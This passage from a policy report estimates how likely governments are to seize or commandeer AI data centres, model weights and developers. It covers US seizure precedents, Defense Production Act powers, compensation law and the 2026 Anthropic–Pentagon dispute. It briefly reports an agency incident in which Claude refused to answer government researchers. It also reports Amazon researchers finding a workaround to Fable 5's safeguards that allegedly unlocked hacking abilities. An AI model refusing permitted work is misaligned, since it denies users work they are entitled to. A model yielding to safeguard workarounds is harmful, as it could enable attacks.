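| On the day | 67% | 86% |
| 1 year | 33% | 71% |
| 2 years | 0% | 57% |
| 4 years | 0% | 29% |
| 6 years | 0% | 0% |

If damaged power lines and missing technicians kept the site offline for the first year after capture, the captor would get only one year of computing out of a three-year hardware lifetime, or five years out of a seven-year lifetime. An oil field left idle for a year would still have nearly all its oil.

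The site would also fall behind other sites. OpenAI's Abilene site has 69% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest site in autumn 2026. If Microsoft's Wisconsin site grows as projected and has the same computing capacity per unit of power as Colossus 2, it will have about 2.7 million H100-equivalents in 2028. If Abilene received no more chips, it would then have 38% of the largest site's capacity. The real drop would probably be larger, since newer chips usually do more computing with the same power.

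These figures matter most to a state that wants to compete at the frontier. Chips keep working after accountants write them off, and they cost little to run compared with their purchase price. A state that can't buy new chips would keep old ones running as long as it could, but it would have difficulty getting everything else the site needs. In Clancy and Naugle's model, chips, electricity, water and skilled workers are separate limits, so a country with plenty of one can still be held back by a shortage of another.

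Weights become outdated even faster. jhallard thinks a model that a government seized would no longer be at the frontier within about three months, and within a year might be worse than what skilled hobbyists could run at home. In early 2026, American laboratories led Chinese ones by about seven months. If China had stolen American weights then, it would have closed a gap that it might have closed within the year anyway, although the weights might also have helped it build its next model.

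### Can an invader profit?

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether conquering a modern economy pays. In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) studied twentieth-century occupations, including Germany's in both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr, Japan's empire, and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He concluded that a ruthless invader could crush resistance and force an industrial society to work for it. He also thought that modern economies made this easier, since cameras and computer records help the police, and people who can't grow their own food must work to eat. His conclusions challenged the view, held by many, that nationalism had made conquest unprofitable because the occupied population would strike, sabotage machines and work slowly.

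Liberman left out the costs of the war and of other countries' retaliation, and he accepted that conquest is usually unprofitable once these are included. Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you*, a sceptical review of the book, stressed these costs. Japan's expansion led to war with a much stronger United States, and Soviet control of Eastern Europe led to NATO and an expensive arms race.

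Brooks found a further weakness in Liberman's choice of cases. Liberman studied only occupations in which the invader had won and had tried to extract something. The conditions that let Germany defeat France quickly in 1940 probably also made France easier to exploit. Germany might have met far more resistance in Britain, but Britain isn't in the sample because Germany never conquered it. Liberman's only post-1945 case, the Soviet empire, is also his weakest. In 1988 a report shocked the Soviet premier by putting Soviet subsidies to East European allies at $17 billion a year.

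An invader might be able to run a data centre well by coercing its staff. A guard can see whether a technician has replaced a failed server or repaired a pump, so threats could keep the site running as long as the spare parts lasted. With weights, the invader might need to coerce someone only once, to get a password or an encryption key. After that, the model would run whether or not its makers cooperated. Coercing researchers to make a better model would be much harder, because a guard can't easily tell whether a scientist is stuck or only pretending to be.

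Brooks's own case rests on how companies now organise production. A conqueror could once take a country's car industry and get nearly everything it needed to make cars. By the 1990s the engine might come from one country, the body panels from another and the transmission from a third. A conqueror who captured the transmission factory would have to build the other parts, convert other factories to make them, or buy them from firms that might refuse to sell. Foreign customers would gradually find other suppliers, because the conqueror might break its promises and its enemies might bomb the factory. Brooks inferred these effects by reasoning, not by counting conquests, and he thought none was decisive by itself.

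The argument is very strong for a plant that makes AI chips, because the plant depends on foreign designs, machines and chemicals. It is weaker for a data centre, because the chips there are already made and will run until they fail. But commercial customers could leave a captured data centre much faster than they could leave a transmission factory, because they can often move their computing to another site over the network. A host state that seized a site to collect the rent might soon have few foreign tenants, but it would lose less if it wanted the computing for its own ministries.

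Dispersed production hardly protects model weights. The data, chips and researchers behind a model may come from a dozen countries, but their contributions all end up in one file. Someone who steals that file has the whole product, though they would still need the rest of the supply chain to make the next model.

In *Crude Calculations*, Coe and Markowitz (2021) ask why powerful countries no longer conquer states whose wealth is easy to extract. They look for the answer in the conqueror's economic productivity, which has opposing effects on the profits of conquest. One effect is to raise the opportunity cost of conquest, because a more productive country gives up more output when it diverts people and money from production.

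A rich country that can build its own data centres has little reason to fight a war for one. The argument is weaker if export controls stop it from buying the chips, as they stop China from buying the best American ones, though smuggling is still far cheaper than war. Brooks argues that states become less willing to conquer as foreign investment becomes easier. Export controls work in the opposite direction by closing off a peaceful way to get what conquest would provide.

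Stealing weights may occupy only a few dozen people, so any large state would give up little other work to do it. Productivity may even make theft more attractive, because a country with many chips can use a stolen model at once and would get much more from it than a poor country with few chips. The decline of conquest is therefore no reason to expect model theft to decline.

### What staff take with them

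The Cairo Review essay warned that a nationalised laboratory could lose its best researchers. Brooks expected a similar problem in knowledge-based industries generally. He thought a conqueror could take a few key people back to its own country, as the Soviet Union did with German scientists after 1945. But he thought even machines would be worth much less without the workers who had learned to use them.

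The knowledge is tacit, meaning people use it without having written it down. In jhallard's account, nobody in the laboratories has a reliable recipe for training a frontier model. Some experiments succeed for reasons staff can't explain, and important choices depend on a few people's judgement. A government could take the code, data and documents and still not know how to use them well.

The essay gives one former employee's guess at how this might happen at Anthropic. In this hypothetical scenario, the government forces the company to change a model, and employees then stop working late and write more memos to protect themselves. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, and their colleagues spend time reorganising. Investors lower the company's valuation, so it struggles to pay for its computing. The government rescues it in return for board seats, and ends up controlling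 a company that is no longer at the frontier.

The real cases in the essay give mixed evidence on how much a laboratory depends on keeping its existing teams. Meta hired researchers from its rivals with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but by early 2026 it still hadn't caught up with the leading American laboratories. This suggests that much of the knowledge belongs to teams and doesn't transfer when individuals move. But Anthropic's founders were senior staff at OpenAI, and OpenAI was still one of the leaders years after they left. A laboratory can survive the loss of an important group if it can attract replacements, though a ministry that had just taken over a laboratory might find it difficult to attract them.

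Seized weights keep working even if the staff leave. A year later, the model can still do everything it could on the first day, even if competitors have something better. For some military uses, reliability matters more than having the newest model, as jhallard accepts, although a small lead may matter a great deal in hacking and strategic planning. A government that mainly wants to use a model can therefore tolerate departures that would ruin a plan to stay ahead of China. If it wants to slow development for safety, the departures may even help.

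The deterrent may also weaken before the end of 2031. Laboratories are trying to automate as much of their research as they can. The essay contrasts a laboratory that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers with one in which 15 executives oversee mostly automated work, and governments have long experience pressuring executives. If a model can do much of the research, whoever copies its weights also copies some of the know-how that used to leave with the staff. The prospect of automation therefore raises the probability of both home takeover and weight theft in the later years, but nobody knows how much of the best researchers' work AI will be able to do.

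### Which older cases to use

No single class of historical cases fits everything a state could seize. The table pairs each of the six events with the older cases that seem closest, and shows whether the differences should raise or lower the base rate.

| Event | Closest older cases | Differences that lower the rate | Differences that raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home takeover | Takeovers of railways, steel mills and arms makers | Researchers can leave, and models age within months | A few firms control most of the assets; automation may reduce the need for staff |
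| Compelled access | Wartime orders to supply goods | The state may need the developer's help to adapt the model | The developer can hand over a copy and keep the original |
| Host-state taking | Expropriation of foreign oil fields, mines and power plants | Chips age quickly, suppliers are foreign, and customers can leave at once | Export controls may leave the host no other way to get the chips |
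| Armed capture | Occupation of industrial regions | The same, plus the cost of war; smuggling is cheaper | Export controls also block peaceful purchases |
| Armed strike | Bombing of factories and power stations | The owner may be able to move the work elsewhere | Large sites are easy to find, and the attacker need not be able to use them |
| Weight theft | Spying on weapons programmes and industrial secrets | The model soon falls behind | Copying is cheap, and the thief gets a finished product |

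The short life of AI chips affects when a host government would seize them, as well as whether it would. An oil field is still valuable ten years after the company has drilled the wells, so a government can wait for a high oil price or an election. A data centre is worth most soon after its servers arrive, so a host that intends to seize one has a reason to do so then, or just after an upgrade.

All the obstacles in the table make an invasion less likely if its purpose is to get the data centre, but they make almost no difference if the army wants the territory and the data centre happens to be there. An occupation counts as armed capture even if none of the servers work afterwards, so the rate at which armies take territory applies with little correction in places where they already have other reasons to fight.

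The corrections also overlap. Suppose a forecaster estimates from older expropriations that a particular host has a 2% yearly chance of taking a data centre. Halving this because chips age quickly, and again because the host can't replace them, gives 0.5% a year, or 2.5% over five years. But the ageing matters largely because the host can't replace the chips, so this counts much of the same difficulty twice. Halving the rate once gives 1% a year, or 4.9% over five years.

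## Takeover by a developer's own government: American law and precedent

The closest precedents for the US government taking over an American AI developer are its seizures of railways, mines and factories, mostly in wartime, and its rescues of failing companies in 2008 and 2009. Some of the laws behind those takeovers have since expired, so a president today may have less power than these precedents suggest.

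### Railways, strikes and rescues

President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways at the end of December 1917 under a 1916 law that let the president take over transport systems in wartime. War traffic had jammed the lines to the eastern ports, and the companies had failed to clear it. The government ran the railways for 26 months and paid the owners a yearly rent equal to their average operating income in the three years to June 1917. It lost roughly $1 billion. In the summer of 1918, after a labour dispute at Western Union, the government also took over the telegraph and telephone networks for a year.

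The seizures of the Second World War were smaller and far more numerous. Waxman and Weitzman (2020), in *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*, put the number in labour disputes at more than four dozen, usually of firms making war materials. *Internal Military Intervention in the United States* cites a lower figure of 34 defence plants, from a 1991 history by Jensen. The counts may differ because not every company the government seized was a defence plant. The standard work, Blackman's *Presidential Seizure in Labor Disputes* (1967), lists the cases individually.

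Montgomery Ward, the most controversial case, was a mail-order and department-store company with 78,000 employees. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to renew a union contract and defied the National War Labor Board, the federal agency that settled wartime labor disputes. President Franklin Roosevelt ordered the seizure of its Chicago plants and offices on 25 April 1944, and two days later soldiers carried Avery out of the building. The seizure did not work well, because Avery could still manage most of the business by telephone. The government returned the company in less than two weeks. In a Gallup poll, about 60% of Americans called the seizure a mistake. After another strike that December, the government seized the company's operations in nine cities and held them for about ten months.

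Attorney General Francis Biddle justified the first seizure of Montgomery Ward partly by citing the company's own conduct. It had obtained tens of thousands of priority ratings for scarce supplies by presenting itself as essential to the war effort, and Biddle implied that it could not now deny being essential. The government could make the same argument against an AI developer that tells Washington its models are vital to national security.

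In 2008 and 2009, the government instead stepped in to rescue companies that were about to fail. It placed the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac under the control of their regulator, lent the insurer AIG $85 billion in return for 79.9% of the company, and took 61% of General Motors as it came out of bankruptcy. Its stake of about 10% in Chrysler was too small to count as a takeover.

The table lists takeovers of whole industries or very large companies that lasted at least 90 days, the threshold for a home takeover.

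| Takeover | Trigger | Length of control | Terms for the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1917 | Jammed war traffic | 26 months | Rent equal to past operating income |
| Telegraph and telephone, 1918 | Labour dispute | 12 months | For the Bell companies, interest and existing dividends |
| Coal mines, 1943 | National strike | About 5 months | Compensation for losses that federal orders caused |
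| Montgomery Ward, 1944 | Strike | About 10 months | Property returned; the lawsuit lapsed |
| Coal mines, 1946 | National strike | 13 months | Property returned, with a new union welfare fund to pay for |
| Railways, 1950 | Threatened strike | 21 months | Company managers kept running the lines |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | Mortgage losses | More than 17 years | They kept their shares but lost control |
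| AIG, 2008 | Near-bankruptcy | About 4 years | At first, about a fifth of the company |
| General Motors, 2009 | Bankruptcy | 16 months as majority owner | Nothing for the old shareholders |

### The rate in war and in peace

From 1917 to 2026 the United States spent about 8.4 years fighting the two world wars and the Korean War. Five of the nine takeovers began in those years, or 0.6 a year. The other four began in the remaining 101.6 years, or 0.039 a year.

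The peacetime figure could be lower. The 1946 coal seizure relied on a wartime law that had not yet expired, and AIG's board and General Motors accepted the government's terms, although both companies had few alternatives. Leaving out all three cases gives one takeover in a century, or 1% a year. The wartime rate is therefore between 15 and 60 times the peacetime rate. The wartime rate would be much higher if the table included single plants, since 48 seizures in the 3.7 years that America fought in the Second World War is about 13 a year.

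"War" here means a conflict for which the government reorganises the economy. There were no comparable takeovers during the wars in Vietnam and Iraq. Including Vietnam would add eight years of war and halve the wartime rate to about 0.3 takeovers a year. During the 2026 war with Iran, the president only authorised voluntary agreements among munitions companies, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. A war with China over Taiwan would probably count as a war in this sense, like the world wars.

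These rates also cover the whole economy, so a forecaster has to guess, with little historical evidence, how often the target would be an AI developer. If AI is one of ten industries that a government might consider vital enough to take over, the rate for AI is 0.1% to 0.4% a year in peace and 6% a year in a major war. That gives a 0.5% to 2% chance over five peaceful years, and a 6% chance in a single year of war. If a third of wartime takeovers would involve AI, the chance in a year of war rises to 18%.

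Most of the reasons for past takeovers apply poorly to AI. AI researchers, for example, have no union that could stop war production with a strike. But the government sometimes took over companies because the employer would not cooperate, as at Montgomery Ward, and a developer that refused to supply the armed forces would be in a similar position. A financial rescue is also possible, since developers spend enormous sums and depend on investors.

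### The steel mills

The table omits the 1952 seizure of the steel industry because the Supreme Court ended it after eight weeks. The United States was fighting in Korea and controlling wages and prices. The steelworkers' contract had run out at the end of 1951, but the union had postponed its strike while a federal board looked for a settlement. In March the board recommended a pay rise. The companies would not pay it unless they could charge more for steel, and the government refused to allow the price increase they wanted. The union then called a strike for 9 April.

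President Harry Truman could have asked a court to delay the strike for up to 80 days under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, but Congress had passed that law over his veto, and the union had already waited longer than 80 days. The Defense Production Act of 1950 also allowed the government to requisition property, but government lawyers thought the procedure too slow for the crisis. Hours before the strike, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents were to stay on as managers for the government. Truman told Congress that it could overrule him, but it took no action.

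The companies sued. Government lawyers defended the seizure with arguments about presidential power copied almost verbatim from the Montgomery Ward case. But Roosevelt could also rely on the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943, which let him seize plants useful to the war effort. Waxman and Weitzman explain that Congress had let that law expire and that Taft-Hartley gave the president no power of immediate seizure. In the trial court, a government lawyer told Judge David Pine that only elections and impeachment limited the president's power in an emergency. Pine ruled against the government on 29 April, but an appeals court let it keep the mills until the Supreme Court could decide.

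On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power to seize property must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave Truman that power. Congress had considered adding a seizure power to Taft-Hartley and rejected it. In a separate opinion that later courts have relied on heavily, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. He put the steel seizure in the weakest group. Truman returned the mills, and 560,000 workers went on strike until 24 July.

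After *Youngstown*, a president cannot lawfully take over an AI company just by declaring it essential to national defence. But Congress can still authorise a seizure, and a president can use any seizure law that Congress has already passed. A critique from the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the decision left private property as vulnerable in an emergency as before. Biddle doubted how far the ruling would restrain presidents in later wars, because he thought the steel dispute had arisen in conditions closer to peace than those of 1944.

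Lawyers could argue over how Jackson's test applies to AI. Congress let the requisition power in the Defense Production Act expire in 1953. An AI developer would say that Congress deliberately took the power away, which would put a seizure in the category where presidential authority is weakest. The government would say that Congress has never considered the seizure of an AI company, which would put it in the category where that authority is uncertain.

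The courts would also have to act faster than they did in 1952, when the Supreme Court ruled about eight weeks after Truman seized the steel mills. Truman could give back the mills, but a government could copy a model's weights in far less time and keep using the copy after returning the company's property. A judge can sometimes issue a temporary order within days, so the developer's best chance would be to sue before it handed anything over.

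### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 had seven titles. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, Congress kept only three in 1953. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes what remains.

| Title | Powers | Possible use with an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| I | Put government orders first, make companies accept them, and allocate materials, services and facilities | Priority use of a model or of computing time |
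| III | Loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies | Money for chips or data centres |
| VII | Voluntary agreements within an industry, a reserve of executives for government service, and requests for information | Reports on training runs and the security of weights |

None of these titles lets the president take ownership of a company. At most, Title I would lead to compelled access.

Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed on 30 September 2025, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, and were restored less than two months later. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that Congress then set a new expiry date of 30 September 2026. In August, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) proposed extending this to 11 December. On 2 September,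 the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) announced that the president had signed a stopgap law funding the government until 11 December and extending a broad range of programmes. In late October, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported new spending under the Act, which is consistent with a renewal.

In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a longer renewal of the Act, to 30 September 2031, but by mid-August the Senate had no matching bill. The Act could lapse again, though Taxpayers for Common Sense found only two lapses in the last 40 years. These add up to about a year, so the Act's powers were available roughly 97% of the time.

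The House bill would also limit Title I to national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Presidents declare national emergencies themselves, so the limit might restrain them very little.

### Can the Act reach a model?

To issue a Title I order, the government would first find that it needs the product for national defence. An agency would then send the developer an order that takes priority over other customers' orders. Under the current regulations, a company can reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A company that refuses a valid order risks criminal penalties. If the developer thought the order unlawful, it would probably comply under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend it.

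Priority use is the easiest thing for the government to demand. Developers already sell access to their models, and cloud companies already sell computing time, so the government would only be requiring them to serve it before other customers. Officials regularly use this power, including for software.

Lawyers disagree about how far the government's demands can go under the Defense Production Act. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) analyses the dispute in which the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against that company. The government's legal position depends largely on whether it is asking for an existing product or a new one. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, thinks that a power to make companies supply new products "ought to be clearly stated in the law", and it isn't. The Federal Emergency Management Agency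 and the Department of Homeland Security take the broader view that the government can compel companies to accept contracts for new products.

If the government wanted a model without the developer's ban on certain military uses, it would argue that this is the same model on different terms. The developer would argue that the restrictions are part of what it sells, and that it offers no one an unrestricted version. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither argument is certain to win. Rozenshtein thinks the wording slightly favours the government, because Title I lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. But Baker points out that presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have had little chance to decide how far it goes.

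The government would find it harder to defend an order that the developer retrain its model. The retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the developer could argue that the order violated its freedom of speech by forcing it to build a system that expressed values it rejected. In 2016 a New York magistrate judge refused to make Apple help unlock an iPhone, but the government had relied on an old procedural law in that case. The Defense Production Act gives it a stronger claim.

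The same reasoning can apply to model weights. Developers of closed models normally sell a model's outputs and keep the weights to themselves. A demand for the weights would therefore resemble a demand for a new product more than a demand for priority access would. The government's case would be stronger if the developer already supplied copies of the weights for use on classified networks, and weaker if the weights had never left the developer's own systems.

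### Other emergency powers

Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 goes further than the Defense Production Act. It lets the president order goods for the armed forces and take over the plant of a company that refuses to supply them, provided that the government pays fair compensation. Congress must already have authorised the purchase. The section covers "articles or materials", and no court has decided whether this includes model weights. It is probably the closest thing to a legal route for the US government to take over an American developer without a new law, although the takeover might cover only one facility rather than the whole company.

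The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is less useful against an American company. After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, the president can freeze property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. The president can confiscate property only if it is foreign and the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked. The government might argue that foreign investment in an AI developer lets it block some of the developer's transactions, but freezing an asset does not let the government run it.

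In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against President Donald Trump's emergency tariffs, which also rested on the 1977 law. The decision makes it riskier for the government to rely on a broad reading of that law. Judges have become more sceptical of officials who claim very large powers from vague wording, and Rozenshtein expects that scepticism to affect the Defense Production Act too.

### What the government would have to pay

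The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, which normally means the market value of what the owner has lost. The 5% stake that OpenAI discussed with the government in July 2026 implies that the whole company is worth about $850 billion, more than half of the record $1.5 trillion annual defence budget the administration was seeking. Few presidents could find that much money without asking Congress, even if the law allowed the takeover.

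Temporary control costs the government much less. It seized the Pewee Coal Company's mine along with many others in 1943 and held it for about five months. The Supreme Court decided in 1951 that this was a taking, even though the managers had stayed in place. The company recovered only $2,241.26, the part of its losses that came from a wartime wage ruling. In 1949, the Court had also required the government to pay an Omaha laundry for the customers it lost when the Army occupied its plant. An AI developer could make a similar but far larger claim if its clients moved to a rival while the government was in charge.

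Copying the weights might cost the government even less. The Supreme Court held in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984) that trade secrets can count as property under the Fifth Amendment, and confidential weights would probably qualify. But courts base compensation on the owner's loss, not the government's gain. If the armed forces used a copy secretly and the developer kept all its commercial customers, the loss might be small. The developer could claim much more if the government passed the weights to a competitor or let them leak. Compensation law therefore makes compelled access more likely than a takeover by the developer's own government.

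### The Manhattan Project was a new programme

People who expect the American government to take charge of AI often cite the Manhattan Project. The Army began it in 1942 and tested the first atomic bomb in 1945. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money.

There was no atomic industry for the Army to take over, so it hired scientists from universities and paid large companies to build and run new plants. DuPont built the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The government took land by compulsion and forced about 1,500 people to leave the Hanford area. But the companies signed contracts and kept their independence, so the project would not have counted as a home takeover.

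In AI, by contrast, private companies already own the weights and most of the chips, and they serve millions of paying customers. Some of the main developers are also part of much larger businesses. A government that wanted only Google's AI laboratory would have to separate it from products and data centres that the rest of the company uses.

The Manhattan Project analogy fits a new government laboratory alongside the private ones better than it fits a takeover. The project cost about as much in today's money as a typical 1 GW data centre, so the United States could afford something of that size. It could use the Defense Production Act to get chips ahead of other buyers, then hire researchers or license a model. That would give the state its own frontier programme without taking over a developer. But one data centre of that size would no longer be enough to put it far ahead of the private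 developers, several of which are building more than one.

### Making private knowledge secret

Congress went much further after the war with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made the government the owner of all fissile material (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and of nearly all the plants that produced it. The Act also classed information about nuclear weapons and the production of fissile material as "restricted data", which is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works for a private company and has never seen a government document. Congress let private companies own reactors under licence from 1954, and fissile material from 1964, but kept the secrecy rule.

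The rule has been hard to enforce once knowledge has spread. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. Publicly released weights would be at least as hard to withdraw.

A frontier model's weights are not generally information about nuclear weapons. If a model could produce a detailed nuclear bomb design, the government might argue that its weights contained restricted data, but this would be a new use of the law. Even if the argument succeeded, the government would gain control over who could see the weights, but not ownership of the company.

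Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office orders a patent applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency decides that publishing it would harm national security. The order lasts a year in peacetime, and the government can renew it. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s. Inventors can ask for compensation, and those who break an order can go to prison. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received a secrecy order for a device that encrypted messages, but the government withdrew the order after a public outcry.

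An AI developer can avoid this law by not applying for a patent. Developers usually protect weights as trade secrets, and a file of numbers would be an unusual thing to patent. A new training method is a more plausible target, but a secrecy order would only stop the developer from disclosing it, so the government would still need another way to obtain the weights.

Congress would need to pass a new law to put AI under controls like those on atomic energy. It passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 almost exactly a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, even though nobody doubted the weapon's power and the government already owned the industry. A frightening demonstration of AI might produce a law more quickly, but AI companies would have far more money and many more users to defend them than anyone had in 1946.

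## Government pressure on AI developers short of takeover

A government that can't easily take over an AI developer may still be able to change what the developer does. In 2026 the Trump administration threatened to commandeer Anthropic's models, excluded the company from federal business, and stopped it from offering its newest models to foreigners. It did this without taking any of the company's shares or weights.

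### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's main model, in 2024. Anthropic's policy for military customers always barred using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop every restriction and accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most other restrictions but kept those two.

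The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records as undisputed that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy and could not see directly how the military used Claude. The Pentagon therefore already had the model and was asking for permission to use it more widely.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its services without the restrictions.

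Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that the threats were contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

The government chose to exclude Anthropic. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with it. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company under two laws. Amodei (2026) argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter he received covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. He offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost while the armed forces found a replacement.

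If Anthropic had complied with an order under the Defense Production Act, that would have counted as compelled access even without a transfer of weights, because the government would have gained a use of the model that the company had refused. The threat alone does not count, and neither do the ban and the designations, which kept the government's own suppliers from using the product.

Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and the department announced a deal with OpenAI on the day of the ban. A buyer with another supplier has less reason to risk a court case by trying to compel the first. The result might have been different if Anthropic had been the only company with a model good enough for the work.

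### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in Washington, D.C., and in California. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the ban on 26 March, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reported. On 27 August she ruled for the company on most of its claims without a trial. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had imposed the penalties without first giving the company a hearing.

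She also treated the government's threat to use the Defense Production Act as evidence against it. She reasoned that officials who truly feared sabotage would not have proposed declaring the company essential a few days earlier, or kept negotiating a contract with it afterwards. But she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, ruling two to one on the second designation, which was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the 2018 Act covers manipulation by "any person". The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm.

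The courts also differed on the nature of the dispute, with Lin seeing retaliation for public criticism and the Washington majority seeing a reaction to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. Lin's order describes an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Lin wrote that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

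On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, of the two designations, only the one under the 2018 Act stays in force.

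If the Washington ruling survives, a government will not have to prove bad faith to exclude a developer that refuses its terms. Exclusion would then be a safer legal tool for officials than the Defense Production Act, but it would not get them a model they need and cannot buy elsewhere. Congress may remove this power. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of the July hearing in California, mentions a defence bill that would stop the government from designating domestic companies for declining contract terms.

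### Why Claude Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the company received a government order to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, including its own foreign employees.

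The order did not mention American customers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company still switched the models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. It said that many weaker models found the same software flaws when it asked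 them to, and that in the one case where Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, every model it tested could do the same.

Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but outsiders with the report could check its claim about the weaker models. The government restored Fable 5 after the company trained a filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The timing fits a narrow fault better than a fundamental one, but it might also reflect reluctance to keep a popular American product off the market.

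The legal basis was weak. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a customer who sends a question and receives an answer never gets the model's weights or source code, so it is hard to say that the developer has exported the model. The letter had a stronger legal basis for covering foreign employees who worked directly with the weights. It also cited a rule about military intelligence in a specific group of countries, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

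No court ruled on the question before the government withdrew the controls. According to S&P Global (2026), a senior Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. One department could therefore cut off most of the world's access to a model by letter, at least for a few weeks.

The order was legally binding and Anthropic obeyed it, but it does not count as compelled access because it made the company withhold a model rather than hand one over. Anthropic later promised to give officials earlier access to powerful new models, assign staff to work beside government testers, and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. These promises come closer to compelled access, and would have counted if the Commerce Department had made them a legal condition of an export licence.

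The department's letter of 26 June, which first let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases. The letter gave no details, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), so it is unclear how much the licence depended on this commitment. Anthropic also says it had already worked with government testers for nearly two years, so it is hard to tell how much the order added.

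The episode came closer to a home takeover than the Pentagon dispute did, but the government controlled only the release of two models to foreigners, for 18 days rather than the required 90. An order covering every new Anthropic model until further notice would have been a much harder case.

The administration did not always need an order to restrict a model's release. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers that month after a government request. Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

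### Ownership by bargain

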